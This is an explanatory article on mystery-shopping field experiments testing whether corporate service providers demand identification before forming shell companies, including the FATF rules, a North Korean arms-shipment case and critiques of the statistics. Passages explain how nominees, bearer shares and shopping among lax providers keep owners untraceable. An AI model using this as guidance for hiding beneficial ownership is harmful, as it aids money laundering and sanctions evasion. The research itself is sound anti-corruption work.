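# Mystery-shopping experiments on forming anonymous shell companies

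## What is an anonymous shell company, and who is meant to identify its owner?

Between 2007 and 2021, the political scientists Jason Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, with several colleagues, posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to form companies for them, to see whether the firms would demand proof of identity. In the largest test, which the three described in *Global Shell Games* (2012), firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 percent of replies, and in 22 percent they asked for none. Firms in the United States and Britain did worse than those in tax havens, the low-tax jurisdictions that sell companies mainly to foreigners.

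### Legal persons and shells

A company is a legal person, which means it can do much of what a human being can, such as go to court, hold a bank account, and buy and sell houses. Most companies also run a business, with staff who make something or provide a service. A shell company is a legal person with no substantive business of its own. In many countries a customer can buy one within hours or days. Prices ranged from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to the 2012 report.

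Most shell companies are lawful and have ordinary uses. Some are holding companies, which own shares in other companies. Two firms may want a neutral vehicle for a joint venture, and an investor may want limited liability, which means that the company's creditors cannot come after the investor's other property. Critics object to anonymous shell companies, which nobody can trace to the people who control them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman write in *Global Shell Games*, the 2014 book named after the earlier report, that such companies have few if any legitimate business purposes.

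An anonymous shell company hides its owner's name from the police as well as from competitors and the press. Plenty of honest customers want confidentiality, and in the researchers' interviews with people in the trade, it was one of the most common reasons for buying a shell company, along with limited liability and lower taxes. A company can offer confidentiality by keeping its owner's name from competitors and the press while still letting the police find it out.

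Police want to find the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company, whether or not its papers name them. The legal owner is whoever appears in the list of shareholders, and that can be another company, which can have a third company as its own shareholder. Only a human being can be a beneficial owner, so investigators have to follow the chain until they reach one. If they stop earlier, they know only that a company owns the bank account or mansion. They cannot question the company or send it to prison, and if they shut it down, the person behind it can buy another.

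In a 2014 blog post also titled *Global Shell Games*, Sharman cites a review of 213 cases of grand corruption. Of these, 150 involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts, and those 150 cases involved $56.4 billion. The researchers warn that exposed cases are unrepresentative because they include only corruption that somebody uncovered. The count is good evidence that corrupt officials like to use shell companies, but it doesn't show how hard it is to get an untraceable one.

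### The arms flight of December 2009

On 11 December 2009, an Ilyushin-76 cargo plane from Pyongyang landed in Bangkok to refuel. Its freight papers listed mechanical parts, but Thai authorities opened the crates and found 35 tons of weapons, including 240-millimetre rockets and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. A United Nations embargo barred North Korea from exporting such weapons. The obvious next step was to find out who had hired the plane.

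Danssaert, Finardi and Johnson-Thomas (2010), in *Mapping the Labyrinth*, traced the plane's lease and charter contracts. A Georgian airline had leased the plane to SP Trading, a New Zealand company less than five months old. SP Trading had chartered it to Union Top Management, a Hong Kong company less than six weeks old. SP Trading's only director was a woman in Auckland who was also a director of at least 50 other companies. Its only shareholder was another company, which Canada's financial intelligence agency found to be the sole shareholder of 1,089 New Zealand companies.

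Both were nominees. A nominee director lends her name to a company's papers and acts on somebody else's instructions, and a nominee shareholder holds shares under the same arrangement. Many countries allow both kinds. Oxfam's *Brokers Without Borders* (2010) explains that the nominee takes on the legal responsibility while the beneficial owner keeps control and stays out of the public record. According to the 2014 book, the Auckland director had worked as a cook at a Burger King and signed company papers for fifteen dollars each. A New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, because she had listed her office as her home, and discharged her once it was clear that she knew of no other crime.

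The Hong Kong company was even harder to trace. Its director was supposedly a man living in Barcelona, but Spanish law enforcement told Danssaert and colleagues that no such person existed. The company that had founded it and the company that served as its secretary had the same sole shareholder, a company in the British Virgin Islands, where the trail ended. Experts reporting to the United Nations (2010) listed layers of intermediaries and shell companies among North Korea's usual ways of masking arms exports.

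Investigators took three and a half years, until June 2013, to identify the owners of SP Trading. A panel of experts reporting to the United Nations (2013) sent requests to more than twelve states, two of which had still not answered. It concluded that a company-formation agent in London had ordered SP Trading on behalf of its actual owners, two Ukrainian men. (The 2014 book still calls the perpetrators unknown, which was out of date when it appeared.) The panel also held that the two men and a Kazakh associate knew the shipment was illicit. Finardi, Danssaert and Johnson-Thomas (2013), in *Ambushed in Bangkok*, dispute that accusation at length. They add that nobody had yet established who was behind Union Top Management, the other shell company, or who paid for the weapons.

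Bearer shares, like nominees, can keep an owner's name off a company's papers. A bearer share belongs to whoever physically holds the certificate. The company has no list of these shareholders, and an owner can transfer a share by handing over the certificate.

### The international rule

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, which more than 180 countries have committed to. The standards are a set of numbered Recommendations. The FATF adopted one revision in June 2003, which Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2003), passed on the following month to the firms it supervised. That version was in force for the first mystery-shopping test and for the start of the worldwide one in 2011. The FATF (2012) adopted a renumbered set in February 2012 and has amended it several times since, most recently in June 2026.

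| Number from 2003 | Number since 2012 | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Banks and other financial institutions | Identify customers and verify their identity |
| 12 | 22 | Certain other trades, including firms that form companies | The same |
| 33 | 24 | Governments | Make sure that authorities can find a company's beneficial owner |

Know Your Customer is the duty to establish who a customer is before serving them. The 2003 wording, reproduced in a Commonwealth Secretariat handbook on money laundering, barred financial institutions from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts "in obviously fictitious names". The rule for governments is more general. *Recommendation 24*, as published by CFATF, the FATF's Caribbean counterpart, calls for authorities to have access to "adequate, accurate and timely information" on who owns and controls companies. The 2012 version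 did not ban nominees or bearer shares, but countries that allowed them had to take effective measures against their misuse and could largely choose which measures to use.

Under the FATF's risk-based approach, firms must scrutinise riskier customers more closely. Its guidance lists warning signs, such as a customer who comes from a country known for corruption or who offers to pay extra for secrecy. This approach is sensible because checks cost money and most customers are harmless. Its weakness is that the firm judging the risk earns its fee by accepting customers. Outsiders can, however, test whether a firm follows the approach. A firm that does should ask a procurement consultant from Uzbekistan for more proof than it asks of a consultant from Norway, or else refuse the Uzbek consultant.

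In 2000, the FATF began publishing a blacklist to get governments to sign up. The first list consisted mostly of tax havens. According to the FATF review that accompanied the Luxembourg circular, 23 jurisdictions were listed in all, and 14 of them had been removed by June 2003. None remained by 2007, according to the 2014 book. The FATF also asked for implementation plans and sent some inspectors. But a government can pass a law in good faith without changing what happens when a stranger orders a company by email, so the problem could remain even though it looked close to solved judging by the laws countries had passed.

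### Who could hold the owner's name

The Council of Europe notes in *Transparency and beneficial ownership* that the FATF rules require states to register companies, but for most other matters specify only a desired outcome. A country could try to get the beneficial owner's name through police investigations, from its company registry, or from the firms that sell companies. The 2012 report concludes that only getting it from the firms is realistic.

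Police have no powers abroad, and most misuse of shell companies crosses borders. The company may be in one country, the firm that formed it in a second and the owner in a third. In the case of the arms flight, the United Nations panel had to write to a dozen governments and depend on their goodwill. Worse, the police cannot obtain a name that nobody wrote down. As one firm replied to an earlier approach by the researchers, "Regarding confidentiality, no information is taken, so none can be given."

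In 2012, most company registries simply filed whatever founders sent them, even though they seemed well placed to record owners' names, since a company comes into existence only by registration. A 2009 FATF review, quoted by Oxfam, found that New Zealand's register listed companies' legal owners but nothing about their beneficial owners. When the FATF blacklisted the Cook Islands in 2000, the government there had no relevant information on about 1,200 international companies that it had itself registered. Findley and colleagues knew of only one registry, Jersey's, that held beneficial owners' names, and they doubted that many others had the capacity or desire to do the same.

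Identifying the owner was left to the corporate service provider, or provider for short, a firm that forms and sells companies. Some providers are sole traders, some are law or accounting firms that also form companies, and a few are wholesalers that look after tens of thousands of companies. They file the papers and pay the government's fee, and many also supply nominees. A provider deals with the customer before the company exists, which is the best time to ask for a passport. For this to work, a government has to license providers, require them to collect proof of identity, audit them and punish those that don't comply. The United States did not regulate them at the time. Findley and colleagues' best argument is that regulation had worked elsewhere. In several countries that regulated providers, nearly every firm that answered their emails asked for documents.

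The weakest part of the argument is its dismissal of registries, which rests on what registries did in 2012, not on any limit to what they could do. Governments later changed their minds about registries. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) describes a reform of Recommendation 24 that year as a turn to registries because the alternatives had failed to give timely access to owners' names. The network campaigns for registries, so its account of the motive may be biased, but governments did move toward them. But a registry that files whatever it receives is no more reliable than the information sent in, so someone still has to check the owner's identity documents.

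Relying on providers can also fail, as it did with the arms flight. The provider that set up SP Trading said that it had taken its instructions from a British company, and that this company was responsible for knowing its own client. When providers sell to other providers, each can know its customer without knowing who will control the company. Where founders can file their own papers, there may be no provider to question them.

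### Posing as a customer

If providers must ask who owns a company, the rule works only as well as thousands of private firms apply it. Officials had mostly judged the rule by reading statutes or by counting prosecutions and the sums seized, neither of which shows how many violations go undetected. Asking firms whether they comply doesn't help much either, because those that break the law have a strong reason to lie.

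An audit study avoids this problem. Researchers pose as customers and record how firms treat them, and because the firms believe the orders are real, they behave as they normally would. Economists and sociologists have long used the method to detect discrimination by employers and landlords. A field experiment is an audit study in which the researchers randomly assign which version of the approach each firm receives. As in a drug trial, some firms get a placebo, here an email from a low-risk customer, and others get an email that differs in a chosen respect, such as a customer from a country with a reputation for corruption. With enough firms, chance spreads the strict and careless ones about evenly across the groups, so any difference in how often they ask for identification, beyond what luck would produce, must come from the difference in the emails. Researchers cannot randomly assign firms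 to Jersey or Delaware, however, so the experiment can show that firms in one place ask for passports more often than firms in another, but explaining why requires other evidence.

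## What did the first test, in 2007 to 2009, find?

Jason Sharman ran the first test alone and under his own name. He asked 54 providers in 22 countries to form a company for him, and 45 gave a usable answer. *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (Sharman 2010) reports that 17 of them offered a company without proof of identity, and that 13 of those 17 were in rich countries, not tax havens.

Sharman's findings first appeared in the press. In March 2009, The Economist's *The G20 and tax* (2009) called them an uncomfortable truth for many leaders of the Group of 20 large economies, who were to meet in London a week later to discuss, among other things, sanctions against tax havens.

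### Whom Sharman asked, and for what

Sharman compiled his list of providers between early 2007 and late 2008. The first half-dozen names came from advertisements in The Economist. Most of the offshore providers came from a trade magazine's directory, and he took only four of its Belize entries so that Belize would not crowd out other countries. Of the 19 providers he contacted in rich countries, he found nine in the same two sources and ten near the top of a Google search.

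His short email mentioned an international consultancy project and stressed confidentiality and low taxes. He wanted to sound like a typical wrongdoer, and consultancy fees often disguise bribes and untaxed income because outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone gave any advice. He also implied that he would bring in little business, which gave providers and banks less reason to break the rules. His interviews with people in the trade suggested that they do so more readily for a client with tens of millions to invest.

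A reply counted as valid if it recommended a company or similar structure and gave prices. Two firms said they didn't form companies, and seven never answered or never sent the details they had promised. Sharman kept writing to the rest until they told him what documents they wanted.

Sharman classed an offer as not anonymous if the provider demanded a notarised copy of his passport, which is a copy that an official has certified as true. Most of these providers also wanted utility bills, and some wanted a bank reference. He classed an offer as anonymous if he only had to type in a name, an address and card details. A card number can give the police a lead, but it doesn't prove who the customer is, since the card may belong to somebody else. Neither definition covers providers that wanted an uncertified scan of an identity document. Sharman counted at least one of these, in Nevada, as anonymous,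 while the later studies put such replies in a separate category.

Six providers suggested placing a trust or foundation above the company, which would have added a layer for investigators to get through. Sharman decided not to test this kind of secrecy. The owner's name can still be exposed if any provider in the chain holds a copy of the owner's passport. Governments can pressure a small jurisdiction, and employees can sell files. In 2006, German intelligence paid an employee of a Liechtenstein bank €4.2 million for the details of 4,500 accounts. Another provider advised a client to destroy his papers and then left documents naming him in an office in Nevada, where tax investigators found them.

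### The replies

In the table, the OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries.

| Where the provider was | Contacted | Valid replies | Asked for identification | Offered a company without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore | 35 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| United States | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other OECD countries | 15 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 54 | 45 | 28 | 17 |

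Of the nine providers in other OECD countries, seven were British, one was Spanish and one was Canadian. In the Bahamas, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Dominica, Nauru, Panama and the Seychelles, every provider that answered insisted on proof of identity, and nearly all said anti-money-laundering rules required them to keep it on file. One provider asked for a notarised passport even though it claimed that "no investigator could determine the true ownership" of the structure it was selling.

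An anonymous company initially cost between $800 and $3,000, slightly less than one for which the provider required documents, apparently because the provider had less work to do.

The published numbers don't quite agree. *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 World Bank study that Sharman co-wrote, lists all 45 replies. It shows only two OECD providers asking for identification, one Swiss and one Czech, while the journal's table shows four. By the list's count, 4 of 30 offshore providers were lax, compared with 9 of 11 in OECD countries other than the United States. The study also contradicts itself about a provider in Singapore. The list shows it forming companies without identification, but a separate account of Sharman's purchase says it first demanded a notarised passport. Correcting either discrepancy would make the offshore providers look slightly better, so neither undermines the main result.

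Sharman's offshore group was also broad. The four lax providers in it were in Belize, Hong Kong, Singapore and Uruguay, and only Belize was on the OECD's 2000 list of tax havens.

These figures are based on the provider's location, which often differed from the company's. Nine of the 13 lax providers in rich countries sold both domestic and offshore companies, and some offered companies from more than 30 jurisdictions. A customer could therefore buy a Seychelles company from a provider in Britain without showing a passport, even if an agent in the Seychelles would have asked for one. Strict providers in a tax haven do not guarantee that anyone knows who owns the companies registered there.

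### From a company to a bank account

A company is of limited use if it cannot receive money, so Sharman went back to the 17 lax providers and asked for a bank account as well. Most now required notarised documents, usually because the bank did. The journal article reports five that did not. The World Bank list again differs slightly, with four of the 17 plus a Liechtenstein provider that required a notarised passport for its companies but not for its accounts.

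Even these accounts were not fully anonymous, since all five providers wanted a scan of an identity document by the time Sharman tried to buy. Only one, in Wyoming, had at first asked for no documents. It had also offered to let an employee stand in for the customer on the tax paperwork, but Wyoming changed its law before Sharman could accept.

Of the 17 providers that Sharman asked about accounts without certified identification, five offered both a company and an account. He writes that an optimist could count those five against all 45 providers and call the rules almost 90 percent effective. That is too generous, because he never asked the other 28 about accounts without certified papers, and the Liechtenstein case shows that providers who are strict about companies are not always strict about accounts. Still, banks were clearly harder to get past than providers, and a much larger study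 of banks later examined this difference.

The Liechtenstein provider ran a bank that claimed a licence from the government of Somalia. Sharman opened two accounts there for €300 each, using a scan of his driving licence. He could deposit money but never managed to withdraw any. He concluded that the bank might be a scam, and that even a dishonest customer has reason to prefer a country with working courts.

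### Three companies

Sharman bought three companies to see whether providers would do what their emails promised.

| | England | Seychelles | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | A British provider | A Singapore provider, which bought the company from a wholesaler in Hong Kong | A Nevada provider |
| Names on the papers | Nominee director and secretary, bearer shares | Nominee director, bearer share | Nominee director and shareholders |
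| Bank | None | A bank in Cyprus | One of the five largest American banks |
| Cost | £515.95 | €1,754, with the account | $3,695, with the account |
| Documents | No identification | Notarised passport copy, bank reference, utility bill, long questionnaire | Uncertified scan of a driving licence |

The English company took less than a day to form, including the 45 minutes Sharman spent filling in forms. The provider entered itself as the first shareholder and then swapped its shares for bearer shares.

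The Economist put Sharman's budget at $10,000, while a Swiss press report translated in Tax Justice Network's *New study* (2009) put it at $20,000. The three purchases cost about $7,000 in total, which anyone hiding a sizable bribe could easily afford.

Sharman designed the other two purchases as a pair. A provider had published a chart rating how thoroughly banks in various countries checked their customers, and the United States was the only country it rated "low". To test this rating, he asked the Singapore provider for the most secret company and account it could supply, and then bought an equivalent in Nevada. The Singapore purchase used the Cypriot bank because it would accept a company with bearer shares. However, the bank demanded certified proof of his identity and kept the only share certificate itself, which removed most of the secrecy that a bearer share offers. The Nevada provider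 and the American bank accepted a licence that showed an old address.

An investigator could probably have found Sharman in both cases, because the licence was real. In Cyprus the investigator would have had a certified passport, but in Nevada the investigator would have had to rely on the customer's honesty. The officials who run American company registries had told the Senate that providers do not try to verify driving licences.

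These two purchases are weak evidence about countries, because there was only one offshore and one in the United States, and the strictest checks on the offshore side came from a bank inside the European Union. They do refute the idea that the most secretive offshore product must offer more secrecy than anything sold in the United States.

Onshore companies also had a better reputation. One provider recommended Delaware because people "might look askance" at a company from Panama or Vanuatu. So a customer could get a company that attracted less suspicion while giving less information about its owner.

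### Would a criminal find it easier?

Sharman admits that his sample was small. Much of his case rests on the argument that if he could set up anonymous shell companies, criminals should have no trouble doing so. He had little money and no contacts, refused to forge documents, and wrote to firms that advertise openly. Criminals can spend more, lie, and use intermediaries who know which firms ask no questions.

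If each reply has a 17-in-45 chance of being lax, a shopper who collects ten replies has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one lax provider. For a company with a bank account, where the chance per reply is five in 45, twenty replies give about a 90 percent chance of success. A rule that most firms obey can therefore do little to stop a determined customer, provided that approaching another firm takes almost no effort and nobody reports the earlier attempts.

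Sharman completed only three purchases, and some of the 17 might have asked for a passport later, since they had only made offers by email. But the World Bank study points out that a firm has no reason to pretend to be laxer than it is, while it may well pretend to be stricter. Some of the 28 providers that asked for documents might have given way if he had pressed them.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that small, discreet firms are laxer than those that advertise. Sharman inferred this from interviews and from the fact that regulators can see advertisements too. But nobody regulated these firms in Britain and the United States, so being visible gave them little reason to be careful. A small firm that gets its clients through bankers and lawyers may also know more about those clients than a website that sells to anyone with a payment card knows about its own.

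Sharman's identity may also have affected the results. According to interviews in the World Bank study, most providers check a customer's name in a screening database, or at least on Google. A provider that looked up Sharman would have found an academic at an Australian university. His email contained warning signs, but some firms may have waived the paperwork because he seemed harmless, and they might have treated an official from a notoriously corrupt country differently. A criminal could give a false name to a firm that checks nothing, so the argument holds for the laxest providers. For the others, it depends on whether they look harder at riskier customers. Sharman sent every provider the same approach, so he could not test this, and the later worldwide experiment varied the customer for this reason.

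### What four American providers can show

Sharman told The Economist that the United States was "worse than Liechtenstein and worse than Somalia". He had only four American replies, all from lax providers. If half of all American providers were lax, a sample of four would all be lax one time in 16. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 40 to 100 percent, so the four replies are weak evidence of how common lax providers were.

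The four American replies are better evidence of a difference from the offshore group. Together, the two groups gave 32 valid replies, and eight were lax, including all four American ones. If the lax replies had been distributed at random, this would have happened only about once in 500 tries.

Sharman chose providers in different ways in different places, which that calculation does not account for. Most of the offshore firms came from a professional directory, while about half of those in rich countries came from Google. Firms that pay to appear at the top of search results may be mass sellers that compete on speed, wherever they are, so part of the gap could be due to the kinds of firm he contacted.

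Other evidence supported this finding. A federal assessment in 2005 had found that Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming offered anonymity rivalling that of well-known offshore centres. The World Bank study added a second round of emails in 2010, with a slightly different letter, and across both rounds 24 of 27 American providers asked for no identification. Sharman recalls in Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016) that a journalist from the American broadcaster NPR bought one company in Belize and one in Delaware in 2012, and that only the Belize firm followed the identification rule.

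None of these was a random sample either. In the far larger worldwide experiment, 41.5 percent of the American providers that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 percent of those elsewhere, according to The Century Foundation's *global shell seekers*. Sharman's four had correctly suggested that American firms were laxer, but greatly overstated how many asked for nothing.

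## How was the worldwide experiment of 2011 and 2012 run, and what can it measure?

Sharman's first test was too small to compare countries with much confidence, and it could not show whether firms checked riskier customers more carefully. Between March 2011 and July 2012, Sharman, Findley and Nielson sent about 7,500 emails under invented names to nearly 3,800 providers in about 180 countries, without buying anything. They varied who the customer was and what he wrote.

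### Finding the providers

Nobody keeps a full list of providers, because in many countries anyone may sell companies without a licence. The researchers compiled their own, mostly by searching Google for phrases such as "company formation" and "business law" for every country in the world. According to the 2012 report by Findley and colleagues, they found 3,773 providers: 1,785 in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries that are not tax havens.

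Since almost half of these firms were American, the researchers ran two experiments. The US sample had 1,722 American firms, and the international sample had the other 63 American firms and the 1,988 from everywhere else. The researchers usually report the two samples separately, but they combined them to calculate that 22 percent of replies overall asked for no identification.

Each firm on the list has the same weight, whether it forms five companies a year or five thousand. The experiment can therefore estimate how often a firm on the list will make a lax offer, but not what share of the world's shell companies are anonymous, because a few lax wholesalers could form more companies than hundreds of strict law firms.

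### The invented customers

The team invented 21 customers, all consultants, the role Sharman had used in his own emails. Each wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his business confidential. He asked what a company would cost and, in all but one version of the email, which identity documents the provider needed. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) explain in *Anonymous shell companies* that the team chose this profile after dozens of interviews with providers and visits to trade conferences in places such as Miami, London and Singapore.

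The placebo customer came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, which the researchers nicknamed "Norstralia": Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. They used eight so that a scandal in one could not distort the whole baseline. According to *Funding Terror* (2014), a law-review article from the same project, they left out Switzerland and Singapore, which also rank as clean, because people associate both with financial secrecy. Each customer had a common male name from his country, and the researchers put two small mistakes into emails from countries where English is not the native language.

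Eleven other versions changed something about the customer or his request:

| Version | What was different from the placebo | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Customer from a country with a reputation for corruption, advising on government procurement | Both |
| Terrorism | Customer from Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen, living in Saudi Arabia and working for Muslim charities | Both |
| FATF | Customer mentions that the FATF requires identification | Both |
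| Penalties | Customer mentions the FATF rule and possible legal penalties | International |
| IRS | Customer mentions that the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, enforces disclosure | US |
| Norms | Customer mentions the FATF rule and the wish of reputable businessmen to do the right thing | International |
| Premium | Customer offers to pay extra for confidentiality | International |
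| US origin | Customer from the United States | International |
| Private body | Customer attributes the rule to a private association of anti-money-laundering specialists | International |
| Private body and FATF | Customer attributes the rule to both | International |
| No documents | Customer does not ask about identity documents | International |

The corruption customers came from Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. The researchers chose countries that most providers would find hard to tell apart, and all eight were in the worst fifth of Transparency International's ranking of perceived corruption.

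Several versions changed more than one thing at once, which makes differences in the replies harder to explain. The corruption customer had a different nationality and a different line of work, and either could have caused a difference in the replies. The terrorism customer had a different nationality, home and clientele, and often an Arabic name. If providers avoided him, the experiment cannot show whether they were worried about the financing of terrorism or disliked dealing with Arabs or Muslims.

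The versions that mentioned the rules have a similar problem. In the FATF version, the customer said that the rules required identification but that he would rather not provide much, if possible. Providers therefore learned about the rule and also that the customer hoped to get around it. A firm that became stricter might have been reacting to either, while a firm that stayed lax had ignored both.

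### Who received which email

The researchers sorted the firms into blocks by type of country (OECD, tax haven or developing) and by whether they were law firms or specialists in forming companies, then randomly assigned the email versions within each block. This gave every version nearly the same mix of firms. Without the blocks, chance could have sent one version to far too many law firms. If law firms rarely answer strangers, that version would then have seemed to discourage providers from replying, even if the lawyers would have ignored any email.

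The researchers also randomised the subject line and body of the email, using 33 texts they had written. Most experimenters would vary only the part they were testing, but two providers who compared notes might have recognised the same email from two different strangers. Allred and colleagues checked whether particular texts had influenced the replies, and adjusting for the texts left the effects of the versions about the same.

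The emails went out in two or three rounds, according to the 2014 book by Findley and colleagues, so a firm heard from about two different customers on average. If the firm did not answer within about a week, the customer sent a reminder. If it answered without mentioning identity documents, the customer asked again. The researchers worked in the United States but made the emails seem to come from Europe and East Asia.

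In the international sample, the researchers sent 1,118 placebo emails and about 400 of each of the other main versions. A large placebo group makes sense because every other version is compared with it. Even so, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. About 8.7 percent of placebo emails led to an offer without identification. If another version had truly cut that to 5.7 percent, a drop of about a third, the difference would have been statistically significant by the usual test only about half the time. So when the researchers report no significant effect, there may still have been a modest one.

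The opposite mistake, finding an effect that isn't there, is also possible. Ten versions and five possible outcomes make 50 comparisons with the placebo in the international sample, and at the usual threshold two or three would look significant by luck alone. The researchers reduced this risk by registering their analysis plan in advance with a research network called EGAP, which left them less room to pick out lucky results later. Allred and colleagues also applied stricter thresholds to account for the number of tests. Many of their results were then no longer significant, though some of the main ones held.

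### Sorting the replies

Two people coded each reply separately, following a written manual, and a senior researcher settled any disagreements. They used five codes. The last column shows how often each outcome followed a placebo email in the international sample.

| Code | What the provider did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Asked for a notarised or otherwise certified copy of official photo identification | 18.9% |
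| Partly compliant | Asked for identification, but not for a certified copy | 16.5% |
| Non-compliant | Offered a company without asking for identification | 8.7% |
| Refusal | Turned the customer down | 11.1% |
| No response | Never answered | 44.9% |

A typical compliant provider, in St Kitts, asked for two reference letters and certified copies of two utility bills and a passport or driving licence. At the other extreme, an American provider told the customer that ordering on its website "should only take 10 minutes".

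The publications define the non-compliant code slightly differently. In the 2012 report it covers providers that asked for no identity documents at all, while Allred and colleagues (2017) apply it to those that asked for no photo identification. A provider that asked only for an electricity bill would be partly compliant under the 2012 definition and non-compliant under the 2017 one. The percentages hardly differ, so either such replies were rare or only the description of the code changed.

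"Non-compliant" means that an offer fell short of the FATF standard, even if the provider broke no law in its own country. The FATF addresses its Recommendations to governments, and a private firm has to follow them only once its government has turned them into national law. The United States had not done this for providers, so an American firm could usually sell a company legally without seeing a passport. Many firms may not have known about the standard, since roughly 70 percent were unaware of it in a survey that the researchers carried out afterwards.

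The researchers' wording sometimes hides this. *Does International Law Matter?*, by Baradaran, Findley and colleagues, reports that about one in seven international actors is "willing to violate international law". More accurately, these firms were willing to fall short of a standard that their governments had accepted but in some cases had never imposed on them.

A compliant code shows that the provider wanted to know its customer, but not that it would have learned the name of every beneficial owner. In many of the emails, the customer had business associates who would presumably own part of the company. The coders looked for a request for at least one certified photo document, so a provider could be coded compliant even if it asked only the man who wrote the email for one.

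These codes are also easy to misread because the five shares must add up to 100 percent, so when one rises, others have to fall. If 20 firms in 100 would ask a placebo customer for a certified passport, but ten of them would ignore an email from someone who looked like a terrorist, the compliant share would drop from 20 to 10 percent even though no firm had become laxer. A fall in compliance is worrying only if the firms that stopped complying have started to make lax offers. When the researchers describe their results, they do not always distinguish a fall in compliance from a rise in lax offers.

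Looking only at firms that replied, to avoid this problem, would bring back the bias that random assignment had removed. If a suspicious customer scares off the careful firms, those that still answer him are a more careless group than those that answered the placebo. Comparing all emails sent, including those that got no reply, keeps the groups alike.

### One experiment, many publications

The team reported on the same emails in several publications: the 2012 report, law-review articles in 2013 (Baradaran and colleagues) and 2014 (*Funding Terror*), the 2014 book, the 2015 article *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, and the 2017 article by Allred and colleagues. Agreement among them is therefore not independent confirmation.

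Their totals differ enough to make them look like separate studies:

| Publication | Emails | Providers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 report | 7,466 | 3,773 | 182 |
| *Funding Terror* | 7,462 | 3,773 | 181 |
| 2014 book | 7,456 | 3,771 | 181 |
| 2015 article | Not in its abstract | 1,793 worldwide and 1,722 American | 177 |
| 2017 article | 2,161 or 2,280 | 1,639 | 176 |

The large differences arise because the articles cover only some of the email versions. Allred and colleagues use only the placebo, FATF, penalties and norms emails from the international sample, so they exclude firms that received only other versions. The 2015 article covers six versions across the two samples.

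The researchers do not explain the small differences in their counts, though they may have removed duplicates or dead addresses as they went along. The international placebo group, for example, has 1,118 emails in the 2012 report, 1,112 in *Funding Terror* and 1,057 in the 2017 article's main table. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's summary for EGAP, gives the same number of emails as the book but only 180 countries. The 2017 article gives 2,161 emails in one place and 2,280 in another. In the 2012 report's table for the US sample, the five outcomes add up to 25 fewer emails than the totals beside them. These discrepancies change the main percentages by less than a percentage point.

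A real replication needs new emails. Sharman's first test used separate ones, though he was also on the later team. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the worldwide test as a repeated experiment that began in 2011–12, so the team did eventually contact providers again. None of the publications in the table includes those later emails.

### The Dodgy Shopping Count

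To make the percentages easier to picture, the researchers converted them into a Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of approaches a customer needs to get one non-compliant offer. *Funding Terror* uses the name Risk Aversion Level for the same measure. If *p* is the share of approaches that lead to such an offer, the count is 1/*p*. A high count means that an anonymous company is hard to get. Across all versions in the international sample, *p* was 0.084, so the count was about 12. The calculation includes unanswered emails because the customer has to send those too.

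With a count of 12, a customer who makes twelve approaches has a 65 percent chance of at least one offer, assuming each approach has an independent 0.084 chance of success. The chance that all twelve fail is 0.916 to the twelfth power, or 0.35. Half of all customers would have an offer after eight approaches, but the unluckiest one in twenty would need at least 35.

The approaches are independent only if the customer picks providers at random from the whole list, which real customers don't do. They may want a company in a certain country, where all the providers work under the same law, or write to several sellers that get their companies from the same wholesaler. In either case, one refusal makes the next more likely.

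Suppose that half the countries had no lax providers, and that in the other half 16.8 percent of approaches succeeded. If each half received the same number of emails, the overall rate would still be 8.4 percent and the count would still be 12. But a customer who picked one country at random and sent twelve emails there would have only about a 45 percent chance of an offer, because half the time that country would have no lax providers. A customer who knew which countries had them would have an 89 percent chance. Serious criminals are more likely to know this, or to pay someone who does, so a count of 12 probably overstates the effort they would need.

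The count is also unreliable for individual countries. The researchers published it for countries with at least 25 approaches and set it at 100 where they had received no lax offers, because 1/0 is undefined. But getting no lax offers in 25 approaches is compatible with a true rate as high as 11 percent, which would make the count nine. A country with that result may therefore be no stricter than the average.

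A high Dodgy Shopping Count also does not show why a place did well. In the Cayman Islands, most of the firms that replied asked for certified documents. Danish firms mostly wanted uncertified ones, and firms in Utah mostly refused or did not answer. *Funding Terror* also ranks countries by the share of replies that either demanded certified identification or refused service. Denmark had no non-compliant replies, so it was among the best on the Dodgy Shopping Count, but it is only about a third of the way up this second ranking.

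Allred and colleagues conclude that a criminal who shops around would get an untraceable company within four attempts on average. Their figure is lower than twelve because they add partly compliant offers to non-compliant ones, which together make up 25.5 percent of emails. With non-compliant offers alone, their data give about 11 attempts. An uncertified scan is easier to fake than a certified copy, but a customer who sends a genuine one has identified himself to the provider. Twelve is therefore the better figure for companies that need no identification, and four applies only to a customer who is prepared to send a false document.

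### Silence

In the international sample, 49 percent of the emails got no answer, compared with 77 percent in the US sample. A provider who distrusts a stranger may delete his email. If most of the firms that didn't reply did this, the rules were working much better than the researchers thought, because a suspicious customer would usually fail to get a shell company.

To check whether silence was a form of screening, the researchers wrote once more to the firms that had never answered. A different customer from one of the placebo countries asked only whether the firm was still in business and helping customers, without mentioning tax, liability or confidentiality. According to the 2012 report, 91 percent of the silent international firms and 92 percent of the American ones did not answer this email either. Firms that ignored even this simple question were probably not screening anybody. They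 may have closed, lost the emails in a spam filter or had no interest in foreign clients.

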